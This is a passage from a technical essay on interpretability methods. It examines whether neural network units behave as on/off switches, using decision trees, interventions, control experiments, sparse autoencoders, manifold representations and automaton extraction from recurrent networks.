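Something similar happens in real language models. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, ranked the 768 units in several layers of multilingual BERT by how well they predict grammatical properties such as tense, number and gender. One ranking greedily selected the units that most helped a probe that assumes bell-shaped activations. Another used no probe and ordered units by the difference between their class averages, the same shortcut that sparse probes use. The greedy ranking was the best of those tested for predicting the property from a small set of units.

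The best units for prediction were not the best ones for changing the model's output. To test this, they moved the activations of the top units in each ranking towards the averages of the other class and counted how often the model changed only the property in question, for example from "makes" to "made". They report results for English tense, Spanish number and Spanish gender, in three layers each. Moving the top units from the ranking by averages changed the property more often than moving those from the greedy ranking in eight of these nine settings and equally often in the ninth, and it took fewer units in all nine.

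The result is weaker evidence than it seems about which units the model uses. The intervention moved each unit by a multiple of the difference between its class averages, so ranking units by that difference selects the ones that move furthest. Part of the ranking's advantage may come from these larger changes.

### Masking the units that a tree names

In work first released in 2021, Hada and colleagues used sparse oblique trees to test whether a network uses the selected units, as well as whether those units are predictive. Each tree replaced the layers after a chosen point in an image network. The researchers then changed the units the tree had selected and ran the network's own remaining layers on the result.

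| | LeNet5, ten digits | VGG16, 16 kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| Units available | 800 | 8,192 |
| Network's test error | 0.61% | 6.79% |
| Tree's test error | 1.67% | 7.90% |
| Splits | 13 | 19 |
| Units used by the tree | 505 | 1,366 |
| Units that a mask needs | about 40 | about 200 |

The masks work because ReLU activations cannot be negative. An oblique split sends an input to the right if its weighted sum is at least 0, and the constants in these trees were close to 0. Setting every unit with a positive weight to 0 leaves only negative contributions, so the input must go left. Adding a small amount to the units with negative weights moves the sum further from the boundary. Doing this for every split on the path to a leaf forces all inputs into that leaf, which guarantees that the tree gives the intended answer but not that the network does.

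Hada and colleagues tried three kinds of mask. They present the results as colour-coded grids of original against new labels, without success rates in percent:

| Aim of the mask | Effect on the network |
|---|---|
| Give every image the label k | worked for every class |
| Give no image the label k | mostly worked, but some images kept the label |
| Change class k₁ to k₂ and leave the rest alone | mostly worked for the pairs shown, with some images going to other classes |

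This is good evidence that the selected units can influence the network's answer. A unit like U in the invented network would have failed the test. The result is weaker evidence that the network normally relies on these units. The first kind of mask removes evidence against class k and adds to the units that favour it. A network can respond to such an artificial change even if nothing like it happens in its ordinary computation. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) cites a 2024 result of this kind, in which an intervention changed the output through a normally dormant pathway.

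Hada and colleagues also zeroed the 83% of VGG16's units that the tree did not use, and the network's predictions stayed almost the same. The remaining 17% are therefore enough for classification, but none of the control experiments kept a random 17% instead. That comparison matters because networks can work well without many of their units. In Antverg and Belinkov's model, zeroing about 400 of the 768 units in an early layer usually left the error rate unchanged, with no clear difference between the rankings.

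In the controls, trees from five random starting points gave very similar results. A sparse linear classifier with a test error of 9.84%, not far above the tree's, produced masks that failed for every class. This shows that a classifier can predict well without finding the units that control the network. However, a linear classifier has no path of splits to follow, so its masks could not be built in quite the same way. An ordinary CART tree had an error of 21.2% with 690 splits, and its masks also failed.

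Another control mixed all the units with a rotation, which loses no information. Oblique trees that could use every unit did equally well on the mixed and original versions. Sparse oblique trees had an error of 11.3% with 335 mixed units, compared with 9.6% with 408 original units. Information about the classes was therefore partly concentrated in individual units, and a search for on/off units depends on this.

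Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán (2025), in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, extended the method to LeNet-5 on Fashion-MNIST. They fitted a tree to the 400 units of the last convolutional layer. With 11 splits, its test error was 11.7%, about one percentage point above the network's. Separating sneakers from bags took 32 units, while separating coats from shirts took 193. An ordinary CART tree on the same layer had an error of 23.4% and more than 2,700 splits. Mouton and Davel's ordinary trees came close to their networks' accuracy on the same dataset, but those trees were fitted to deep hidden layers in which each class had few distinct codes.

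To test the units at a single split, Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán kept those units and set the others to 0. The network could then recognise only certain classes. They conclude that small groups of units are "entirely responsible" for particular classes, but the experiment shows only that each group is enough to recognise its classes when the other units are set to 0. Showing that a group is necessary would require setting that group to 0, keeping the other units, and checking whether accuracy falls more on those classes than on the rest.

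They also tested one explanation by editing a picture of an oddly shaped bag that the network had labelled as a shoe. The units at the relevant split responded mainly to the upper left of the picture, where bags usually have a corner and shoes have a gap. When the researchers drew in the missing corner, both the network and the tree classified the picture as a bag. The edit changes the input realistically and needs no artificial activations, but it is a single example, and many units can respond to the same corner.

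### Controls for a claim about a unit

A large effect or a high accuracy means little without knowing what would happen by chance. Four comparisons cover different ways in which a selected unit can mislead:

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Refit with shuffled labels | the search found a chance pattern, or the classifier memorised the answers |
| Refit on an untrained network | the data and the architecture produce the unit without any learning |
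| Intervene on random units of matched variance | any change of that size would do similar damage |
| Refit on resampled inputs | the tree's choice depends on a few inputs |

**Shuffled labels.** In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real labels and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored about the same on real labels, 97.3%, but 92.8% on random ones. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so it could have memorised most of its answers on the real labels.

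A deep tree can memorise in the same way. But if each image occurs only once, random labels in the training set don't help predict the random label of a new image, so any tree's accuracy on held-out random labels is close to chance. A more useful test is to shuffle the labels many times, repeat the whole search each time, and count how often the best unit does as well as the one found with the real labels.

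Shuffling the labels should leave any obvious shortcut in place. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict success from hidden states at different positions in a model's written reasoning. If success rates differ between positions, a probe could do well just by detecting the position. One of the controls therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which leaves each position's success rate unchanged. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in the other. Similarly, if medical scans come from two hospitals with different rates of disease, a researcher should shuffle the labels within each hospital.

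Scores on random labels depend on the activations as well as the classifier. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), they fell substantially when the activations came from a random model instead of a trained one. A difference in selectivity between two layers may therefore mean only that one layer makes individual words easier to recognise. No version of this control tests whether the network uses a unit; U in the invented network, for example, would pass it easily.

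In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, after replacing each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, used a trained model and found that the SAE's directions stayed close to random. In the study by Heap and colleagues, a larger language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge which marked words had really activated them.

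The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model but were further apart in the smallest ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that kept the trained weights but gave each word a new random input vector at every occurrence. A likely reason is that a random network still responds consistently to the same word, so it can have a latent for "serendipitous" that is easy to describe. However, latents from random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, whereas those from trained networks covered a wider range of words in later layers.

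Trees face the same problem when classes differ in something simple, such as a word, a colour or the amount of ink. Random weights preserve many such differences, so a tree may well find a unit that tracks one of them among hundreds of random units. To support the claim that training produced a unit, one should fit the same kind of tree to a randomised copy of the network and show that it does worse. The copy should keep the scale of the trained weights, because Heap and colleagues found that such copies resembled the trained model more closely than the model's actual starting point did.

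The size of this baseline depends on the data. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. Even if the random copy gives a strong result, the trained network may still use the unit, since training can make use of features that were there from the start, and only an intervention on the trained network can show whether it does.

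**Random units of matched variance.** Replacing a unit with its average will have little effect if the unit hardly varies, whatever its role, but may disturb the network if the unit varies a lot, even if it has nothing to do with the class. A fair test therefore compares the selected unit with random units from the same layer that vary about as much. Jiang did this with directions in activation space, using random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe's. Removing the random directions reduced accuracy by at most 0.4% in relative terms.

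The spread of the random results matters as much as their average. Suppose changing the selected unit alters 12% of the labels, while changing random units alters 2% on average. If the random results have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the selected unit's effect is 10 standard deviations above their average, which is clearly exceptional, but if the standard deviation is eight points, the effect is only 1.25 standard deviations above it. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) standardises its results in this way for both random labels and random directions, because the two controls differ more in their spread than in their averages.

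**Resampled inputs.** Resampling usually means drawing as many inputs as the original set contains, with replacement, so each sample leaves out about 37% of them. If a researcher fits one tree to each of 100 such samples, a unit that appears in 95 of the trees is a stable choice. Two units that each appear in about 50 trees, but almost never together, are probably near-copies, and it would be arbitrary to base a claim on either one. However, stability is not evidence that the network uses a unit, since U would also appear in nearly every tree.

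### When removing a used unit changes nothing

The opposite error is to conclude that a unit doesn't matter because its removal has no effect. Suppose that two units, u₁ and u₂, are both 1 for class 2 and 0 for class 1, and that

margin = u₁ + u₂ − 0.5

For an input from class 2, the margin is 1.5. Removing either unit lowers it to 0.5, so the answer stays the same. Removing both lowers it to −0.5, so the network gets every input from class 2 wrong. Each unit contributes to the decision, but removing one at a time and checking only the answer would not distinguish either from the disconnected unit U.

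Jiang found that information often survives the removal of a single direction. The experiments used small sequence models that tracked, for example, the depth of nested brackets or whether a string contained an odd number of 1s. After removing the direction that a probe had found, Jiang fitted a new probe to the remaining activations. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within two percentage points of the original probe's. On the bracket task, removing one direction reduced a transformer's accuracy by nearly a third, although a new probe still recovered the depth perfectly.

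Jiang argues that neither a large loss nor a small one shows whether the model needed the information. For a claim about a particular unit, only a small loss is ambiguous. A loss that is large compared with suitable controls shows that the network uses the unit, even if the same information exists elsewhere.

The remedy is to remove the whole group. Jiang removed directions one at a time until no linear probe did better than chance, then deleted all of those directions inside the running model. This lowered the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while deleting random groups of the same size lowered it by less than 3%. For one of the pretrained models, removing a single direction had reduced accuracy on the odd-or-even task by only 0.02%.

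The equivalent for a tree is to delete the selected unit's column, refit the tree, and repeat until held-out accuracy is close to chance. The researcher then intervenes on all the selected units together, and separately on random groups of the same size and similar variance. The random groups are essential because removing enough units will damage any network. On the bracket task, even random groups began to cause noticeable losses when they contained more than 32 directions. Jiang's procedure may leave behind information that only a nonlinear probe can read, and the tree procedure may leave behind XOR pairs.

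A large effect from removing the group shows that the network uses the feature, but not that it uses the unit at the top of the tree. If U had a connected near-copy, removing both would change the answer only because of the copy. To test a single unit, one can remove the whole group and then restore only that unit. Restoring U would leave the answer as it was with both units removed. In the network with two redundant units, restoring u₁ alone raises the margin for class 2 back to 0.5 and corrects the answers.

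The layer that gives the best predictions may also be the wrong one to test. In every pretrained model that Jiang studied, probes were most accurate several layers after the layer where removing the probe's direction did the most damage. So a tree that performs best on the last hidden layer doesn't show that the network forms its decision there.

### What value to put in the unit's place

"Removing" a unit usually means setting it to 0, but 0 is not a neutral value for every unit. Suppose a unit's activations form two equally common clusters, around 5 when it is off and 6 when it is on, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The unit never outputs anything close to 0, so later layers have never received such a value from it. Sharkey and colleagues warn that such perturbations can take a model outside its training distribution and cause unusual behaviour.

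If a constant c replaces every activation, the average squared change is

σ² + (μ − c)²

so it is smallest when c is the unit's mean. Replacing each activation with the average of the opposite state changes it by about 1 in either direction.

| New value | Average squared change | Normal for this unit? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.5 | no |
| Overall mean, 5.5 | 0.26 | no, it lies in the gap between the clusters |
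| Average of the opposite state, 5 or 6 | 1.01 | yes |

Swapping the on and off averages is milder than setting the unit to 0 because the change is much smaller and the new value is one that the unit often takes. It also matches the tree's description, in which the unit can only be on or off. Suppose that the unit's activation averages 6 when on and 5 when off, that this activation is added to the score for "cat", and that "cat" leads by 3 points when the unit is on. Swapping in the off average reduces the lead to 2, so the answer doesn't change. Setting the unit to 0 puts "cat" 3 points behind, so the answer does change. A researcher who only tried 0 would conclude that the on/off state decides the answer, when most of the effect comes from removing the contribution of 5 that is present in both states.

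A ReLU unit outputs 0 when it is off, so setting it to 0 switches it off. But this changes nothing for inputs where the unit was already off, so it doesn't test what happens when the unit turns on. Swapping tests both turning the unit on and turning it off and, unlike the sign flips in Göring and colleagues' experiments, keeps the unit's output within its possible range.

A test can also miss an effect by changing too little. When Antverg and Belinkov set 50 units associated with Spanish gender to 0, the model made errors on only 1% of words. When they moved the same units towards their averages for the other gender, it made errors on 49%, and in 37% of all cases it changed only the gender. For these moves, they multiplied the difference between the averages by up to 8, so some units probably ended up far outside their normal range. Smaller multiples changed the gender less often, and larger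 ones caused more unrelated errors. Moving 50 units by the difference without multiplying it may have had too little effect because the other 718 units still indicated the original gender.

Values that are normal for each unit can still form an abnormal combination. If two units always switch on together, turning off only one creates a combination that did not occur in training. Swapping the whole correlated group avoids both this problem and redundancy. Another option is activation patching, which copies the group's activations from a real input of the other class. This is particularly useful for convolutional kernels. A tree may describe a kernel by its average activation over the picture, but the later layers receive the full pattern of activations, and many different patterns have the same average. Copying the pattern from another picture avoids having to invent one.

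## Where on/off states misdescribe the representation

An intervention can show that a network uses a unit without showing what the unit's on and off states mean. Take two yes/no concepts, a and b, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent, and suppose that a layer stores them in two units as

u₁ = a + b and u₂ = a − b

As in the earlier example without superposition, the concepts' directions are rotated by 45 degrees from the units.

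| a | b | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Each unit has three values, so there are two useful places to put a threshold on it. None of the four resulting conditions is a or b alone:

| Condition | Holds when |
|---|---|
| u₁ > 0.5 | a or b |
| u₁ > 1.5 | a and b |
| u₂ > 0.5 | a and not b |
| u₂ > −0.5 | a or not b |

A tree can still predict a perfectly:

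```
if u₁ is above 1.5:                a is present
otherwise, if u₂ is above 0.5:     a is present
otherwise:                         a is absent
```

The first split picks out the inputs with both concepts, and the second picks out those with a alone. The tree is 100% accurate, including on new inputs, but neither split by itself separates the inputs with a from those without it. If the four combinations of a and b are equally common, the conditions "a and b", "a and not b", "a or b" and "a or not b" each reduce the Gini impurity from 1/2 to 1/3, and each can start a perfect tree with two splits. How the program breaks the tie is all that determines whether the tree uses "a and b" with "a and not b", or "a or b" with "a or not b".

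Changing one of these units affects both concepts. An input with both concepts has u₁ = 2 and u₂ = 0. Lowering u₁ to 1 turns off the tree's first switch, but the pair (1, 0) matches no row of the table, and solving for the concepts gives a = b = ½. Removing a alone requires subtracting 1 from both units. An oblique split on u₁ + u₂ isolates a, because the sum equals 2a.

The tree also works only if the concepts have a fixed strength. If b occurs alone with a strength of 1.6, then u₁ = 1.6 and u₂ = −1.6, and the tree wrongly outputs that a is present, even though the sum u₁ + u₂ is still 0.

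A sparse autoencoder would help if a and b rarely occur together, because its latents can point in any direction. One could lie along (1, 1) for a and another along (1, −1) for b. But if a and b often occur together, a third latent along (1, 0) lowers the sparsity penalty. With decoder directions of length 1, the penalty for the input (2, 0) is √2 + √2, or about 2.83, using the latents for a and b, but only 2 using the third latent alone. The latent for a then stays off whenever b is present, so it represents "a and not b", the same error as with the threshold on u₂.

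### A step function at every node

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether two values per unit are enough to run a real computation. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. A network with few connections is less likely to spread a concept over many units, so rotated concepts should be less of a problem.

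They wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each task they searched for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that reached a loss of 0.15 (a probability of about 86% for the right answer) with all other nodes frozen at their average activations. A node is one neuron, one attention channel, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, the running vector that passes through the whole model. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on ordinary text.

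The test put a step function at every node of a circuit:

ψ(x) = l if x < (l + r)/2, and r otherwise

Each node can then output only the low level l or the high level r. These levels preserve the typical magnitude of each state, which makes the test milder than replacing activations with 0 and 1. Gao and colleagues fitted them as follows:

1. Find the node's lowest and highest activations, and try thresholds a quarter, half and three quarters of the way between them.
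2. For each threshold, set l and r to the average activations below and above it. Keep the pair that harms performance least.
3. Train while gradually turning the node's original output into the step. The parameter that controls the change falls as (1 − progress)⁵, so it is down to 3% halfway through.

Many tasks could still be performed after binarising, though Gao and colleagues call the results very noisy. All the circuits started from the same task loss, so any differences afterwards came from binarising. Among models with the same number of nonzero weights, larger ones tended to be easier to binarise. Among models of the same total size, the less sparse ones were easier to binarise, even though sparser models had smaller circuits. This may be for the reason González and colleagues gave for their pruned networks, which is that units with fewer connections needed more than two states.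 If so, a network with small circuits may have units that are harder to describe as switches.

One node in the bracket-counting circuit is an exception because it has three meaningful values: outside a list, inside a list, and inside a list within a list. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far, and stores the result as the nesting depth. A later attention head compares this depth with a threshold to determine whether the model outputs one closing bracket or two.

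The averaging causes a failure that an on/off description would hide. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1. After ten tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average is 0.05, lower than that of the short flat list. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long nested lists would make the model write one bracket instead of two, and they did. The same attack worked on dense models of similar ability. Someone who had labelled the node "on inside nested lists" after looking at short examples would have had no reason to expect this failure.

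Other exceptions are attention channels whose activations grow steadily through the text, which makes the model attend more to recent tokens. Their function is easy to understand, but on/off states could only separate earlier tokens from later ones.

Gao and colleagues also describe a stricter standard for claiming that a unit is a switch. If an activation above x means that a variable contains a string, replacing it with any other normal activation above x should leave performance unchanged. Their models met this standard on some tasks but not all. This test shows whether anything besides the unit's state matters, so it complements swapping the unit to its opposite state, which shows whether the state itself matters.

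### Quantities stored along a curve

Representing some quantities takes several units and many values. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line already contains. Its average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe, which reads the count along a single direction, still predicts it with an R² of 0.985 after the first layer, so accurate prediction did not reveal the form of the representation here, as with the rotated concepts.

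Ten latents, from a dictionary trained much like an SAE, divide up this curve. Each is active over a range of counts, and neighbouring ranges overlap. For example, one latent is on from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. If only their on/off states were known, the count could be placed within a zone of ten characters:

| First latent | Second latent | Count |
|---|---|---|
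| on | off | 35–45 |
| on | on | 45–55 |
| off | on | 55–65 |

In one test prompt, the line is 50 characters wide and already has 42. The next word, "aluminum" with its full stop, needs ten more, so the model should start a new line. The first zone leaves between 5 and 15 characters free, which isn't precise enough to determine whether the word fits. The latents' magnitudes help locate the count within the zone, and interpolating between the two or three active latents closely reproduces the average activations for all 150 counts. The model's own count is also somewhat imprecise, since probes for individual counts had a typical error of five characters.

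Interventions confirmed that the model uses the curve. Deleting the six dimensions damaged the model's predictions much more when the next token was a line break than otherwise. Gurnee and colleagues also replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for another count. This changed the model's prediction about the line break, even when they made the replacement only within those six dimensions.

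They give two reasons why one number would not be enough. First, to keep 150 counts equally far apart on a single axis, the largest activation would have to be far greater than the smallest, which transformers handle badly. Second, the model has to compare the count with the line width. If each is a single number, an attention head can only multiply them, and the product grows steadily with no special value at the end of the line. If each is instead represented by a curve in several dimensions, the head can rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other just before the line is full.

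Other concepts have a similar structure. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) finds the positions of stars and other objects on the celestial sphere, which need two coordinates, in seven open models. In all but one model, a linear readout predicted held-out positions with R² of up to 65–85% and median errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees. These results show that the information is present, but they do not test whether the models use it.

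An SAE often splits such a structure among many latents. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five kinds of SAE on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and examined concepts such as temperature, colour and years. Reconstructing a curve took many more latents than it has dimensions, and most latents covered only part of it, although a few could in principle span the whole curve and stay active along it. For years, some latents responded to a decade and others to the last digit, so they activated once every ten years. Someone looking at one of these latents alone would probably call it a detector for a few unrelated dates.

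The on/off states of a whole group of latents were more useful. Bhalla and colleagues wrote each latent's state as s = +1 or −1 and fitted a model from physics, the Ising model:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ)

The term hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is on, and Jᵢⱼ measures whether latents i and j tend to be on together (positive) or to exclude each other (negative), after accounting for the other latents. Latents that cover different parts of one curve exclude each other, so a strong link of either sign can indicate that two latents belong together. In a small test on nine latents from three known concepts, these links recovered the groups more clearly than correlations between magnitudes or the latents' directions did. Bhalla and colleagues consider the method an unreliable workaround when latents respond to several things. Still, the result suggests that on/off states can be enough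 to find which units belong together, even if discarding magnitudes makes it harder to tell what the units represent.

A curved representation can still be made up of simpler features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) argues that one-dimensional features should be able to rebuild such shapes, and recovers geometric structure from twelve latents related to months. The disagreement is partly about which description is more natural. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) proposed using continuity as a guide. If a model placed midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would favour a continuous feature over a set of separate ones.

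### Seven days on a ring

The days of the week became the standard example because their activations lie in calendar order around a circle. Engels and colleagues found that "early" in the day moved the activations slightly towards the previous day, and "late" moved them slightly towards the next. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved activations along fitted curves and found that distances along the curve matched distances between the model's outputs. Both results seemed to support a continuous ring.

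In *Spokes, not a Ring* (October 2026), Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim found that the ring behaves more like seven separate states. Their main results are from Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved the activation around the ring at an early layer, the model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. At layer 28, near the end of the model, the output changed smoothly, as it had in the earlier work, which also intervened late. Gupta and colleagues argue that late activations translate almost directly into output scores, so a smooth change there is weak evidence of how the model represents days.

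They then looked for something that might fill the space between two days:

| Candidate | Result |
|---|---|
| Time of day | moved activations by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart |
| Uncertainty between two days | moved activations towards the centre, along the line for one of the days |
| Context in ordinary text | shifted all seven days together and left seven clusters |

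Phrases such as "very rainy" moved the activations about as far as times of day did. Pushing an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A push of the same size in a direction outside the ring made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore seems to store the time of day outside the ring.

The result supports discrete states, but not one on/off unit per day. Suppose two units store the ring's horizontal and vertical coordinates, with the seven days equally spaced. A threshold on one unit can separate a single day from the rest only if that day is the furthest left, right, up or down, so at most four of the seven days can have their own threshold. Other thresholds pick out runs of neighbouring days. A weighted sum of the two units can separate any single day from the rest. Distance from the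 centre also gives a measure of confidence, which a state that records only "Monday" discards. For sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", this distance was 21–27% smaller when the two days were equally likely.

Days of the week are an easy case for discreteness because there are only seven and each has a name. The tokens for those names account for part of the step pattern, but a weaker pattern remained when Gupta and colleagues excluded those tokens. They left concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, to future work.

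### Different meanings at different activations

Haider and colleagues tested their claim that one unit carries different concepts in different activation ranges by comparing two ways of erasing a topic from a model. One sets the units most active for that topic to zero on every input. The other sets a unit to zero only when its activation is within the topic's range. If the ranges differ in meaning, the second method should do less harm to other topics. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, on two collections of texts:

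| Model and texts | Target, whole unit | Other topics, whole unit | Target, range only | Other topics, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 15.5 | 84.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia | 81.0 | 15.4 | 78.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, news | 93.4 | 66.0 | 93.5 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, encyclopedia | 99.2 | 91.2 | 98.6 | 66.3 |

In GPT-2, which the researchers had fine-tuned for these tasks, the ranges isolate a topic fairly well. In Llama, which they used without fine-tuning, erasing one topic still reduced accuracy on the others by about half to two thirds. The ranges clearly differ between topics, since otherwise the two methods would have the same effect, but a difference in average activation is enough to explain this. If a unit's activations for two topics form bell curves of equal width with averages one standard deviation apart, a range extending 2.5 standard deviations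 on either side of the first average covers 93% of the second topic's activations. With averages three standard deviations apart, it still covers 31%.

*Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) reports that the categories that activate a unit overlap across its activation range instead of occupying separate segments, and that the inputs become more uniform as the activation rises. A high threshold would then give a purer "on" state than a low one, but no set of thresholds would divide the range into segments with one meaning each.

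Magnitude can matter even when a concept has its own direction. In a network with ReLU units, doubling all the activations in one layer can push units in later layers past their thresholds, so the later activations change direction as well as size. In an example from *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022), scaling up the hidden activations for a picture of a cougar made the network classify it as a cheetah.

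The same work shows that a complete on/off code can recover much of the information that each bit loses. Each state shows which side of a boundary the activations are on, and many boundaries together confine them to a small region. Suppose that three later units turn on when an activation x exceeds 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The code 110 then places x between 1 and 1.5. Black and colleagues grouped inputs to GPT-2 by their codes and found that the groups still had consistent meanings. A shallow tree keeps only a few of these boundaries, so it cannot rely on the complete code to recover the lost information.

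### Finite-state machines that are not there

Dividing activations into regions can also create structure that the network does not have. *Fool's Gold* (Kolen, 1993) made this argument about recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and pass their hidden activations to the next step. Researchers were dividing those activations into regions and treating each region as a state of a finite-state machine. Such a machine has a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol.

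Treating a region of activations as a single state works only if any two activations in the region lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Kolen showed that this can fail however small the regions are. He built a network with three hidden units that outputs A if the first unit is negative and B otherwise, then ran it from 1,000 starting activations inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step, some gave A and others B. By the fiftieth, they had spread over the network's whole range of activity.

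A rule with one number shows why. At each step, double x and drop the whole part, so that 0.6 becomes 0.2. Call x "on" if it is above 0.5:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First start | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Second start | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| States | off, off | on, on | off, off | off, off | on, on | on, on | off, on |

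The rule is deterministic, but its on/off record looks random because "on" is sometimes followed by "on" and sometimes by "off". Making the regions half as wide keeps the description correct for only one more step, because the distance between the two numbers doubles at each step.

Kolen's second argument is that a system's apparent complexity can come from how the observer divides its states. Suppose an observer watches a dot on a spinning wheel and records at regular intervals whether it is on the right (r) or the left (l). The record consists of runs such as rrrlll, in which the two lengths differ by at most one. Across many wheels with different speeds, the possible runs form a context-free language. No finite-state machine can produce exactly this language, because it would have to store counts of any size. If the observer divides the same wheels into three regions instead of two, the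 language becomes context-sensitive, a still more complex class.

The first argument applies less to feedforward networks, where researchers usually fit trees. Kolen accepted that grouping activations works in these networks because their layers keep neighbouring points close together. Very steep layers, or a very large number of layers, can still separate neighbouring points, but the number of steps is fixed. The second argument applies to any threshold, because the number of states a smoothly varying unit appears to have depends on how often the tree splits on it.

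### Letting the network correct the regions

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, replied to part of this problem by changing the regions whenever the network shows that they are wrong. They work with networks that accept or reject a sequence, and compare two descriptions of the network:

1. A standard learning algorithm, L*, asks the network to classify chosen sequences and proposes the smallest finite-state machine that fits the answers.
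2. A second machine comes from dividing the hidden activations into regions, starting with a single region.
3. When the two machines disagree about a sequence, the network classifies it.
4. If the proposed machine was wrong, the sequence goes back to L* as a counterexample. If the regions were too coarse, a classifier splits one of them in two.
5. The comparison starts again, until the two machines agree or time runs out.

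The splits form a decision tree on the hidden activations, with the regions as its leaves. The first split sets thresholds on about ten individual units, so that the procedure doesn't settle too early on a machine that is too simple. Later splits can be curved and use all the units at once, unlike those of an ordinary tree.

The method extracted machines from networks trained to recognise nine random languages, each with a correct machine of ten states. Eight of the extracted machines had ten or 11 states, and the ninth had 155. Averaged over the three networks of each size, the machines agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of test sequences. Weiss and colleagues also tried an older method that divides every unit's range in half, which amounts to using the complete on/off code. It failed to finish within 1,000 seconds and often produced more than 60,000 states. Its machines were usually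 over 99% accurate on the sequences they covered, but they covered almost none of the longest ones. Even the smallest networks had 2⁵⁰ possible codes, so the accuracy may have been high only because nearly every activation had its own state.

This answers much of Kolen's objection about measurement. Every state in the final machine is there because some actual sequence requires it, so a careless choice of regions cannot add complexity. The counterexamples also exposed mistakes in the networks. One network trained to recognise simple email addresses scored 100% on 2,000 test examples, yet it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign.

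Extracting a finite-state machine from a network does not make the network finite-state. Weiss and colleagues trained networks on balanced brackets, a language that needs unlimited memory. For one of these networks, each correct counterexample extended the machine by one level of nesting, and it reached a depth of eight before time ran out. The machine was 99.98% faithful to the network on the training data, but its states reflect how deep the search had gone. For the email network, the last complete machine had 134 states and did little better than chance. Agreement between the two machines does not guarantee that they match the network, because both can be wrong about an untested sequence.

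The method also does not show that the machine's states exist inside the network. L* builds the machine from the sequences the network accepts and rejects, and uses the hidden activations only to look for counterexamples. Two networks that accept the same sequences have the same smallest machine, even if one stores its state in a few on/off units and the other spreads it over hundreds of continuous units.
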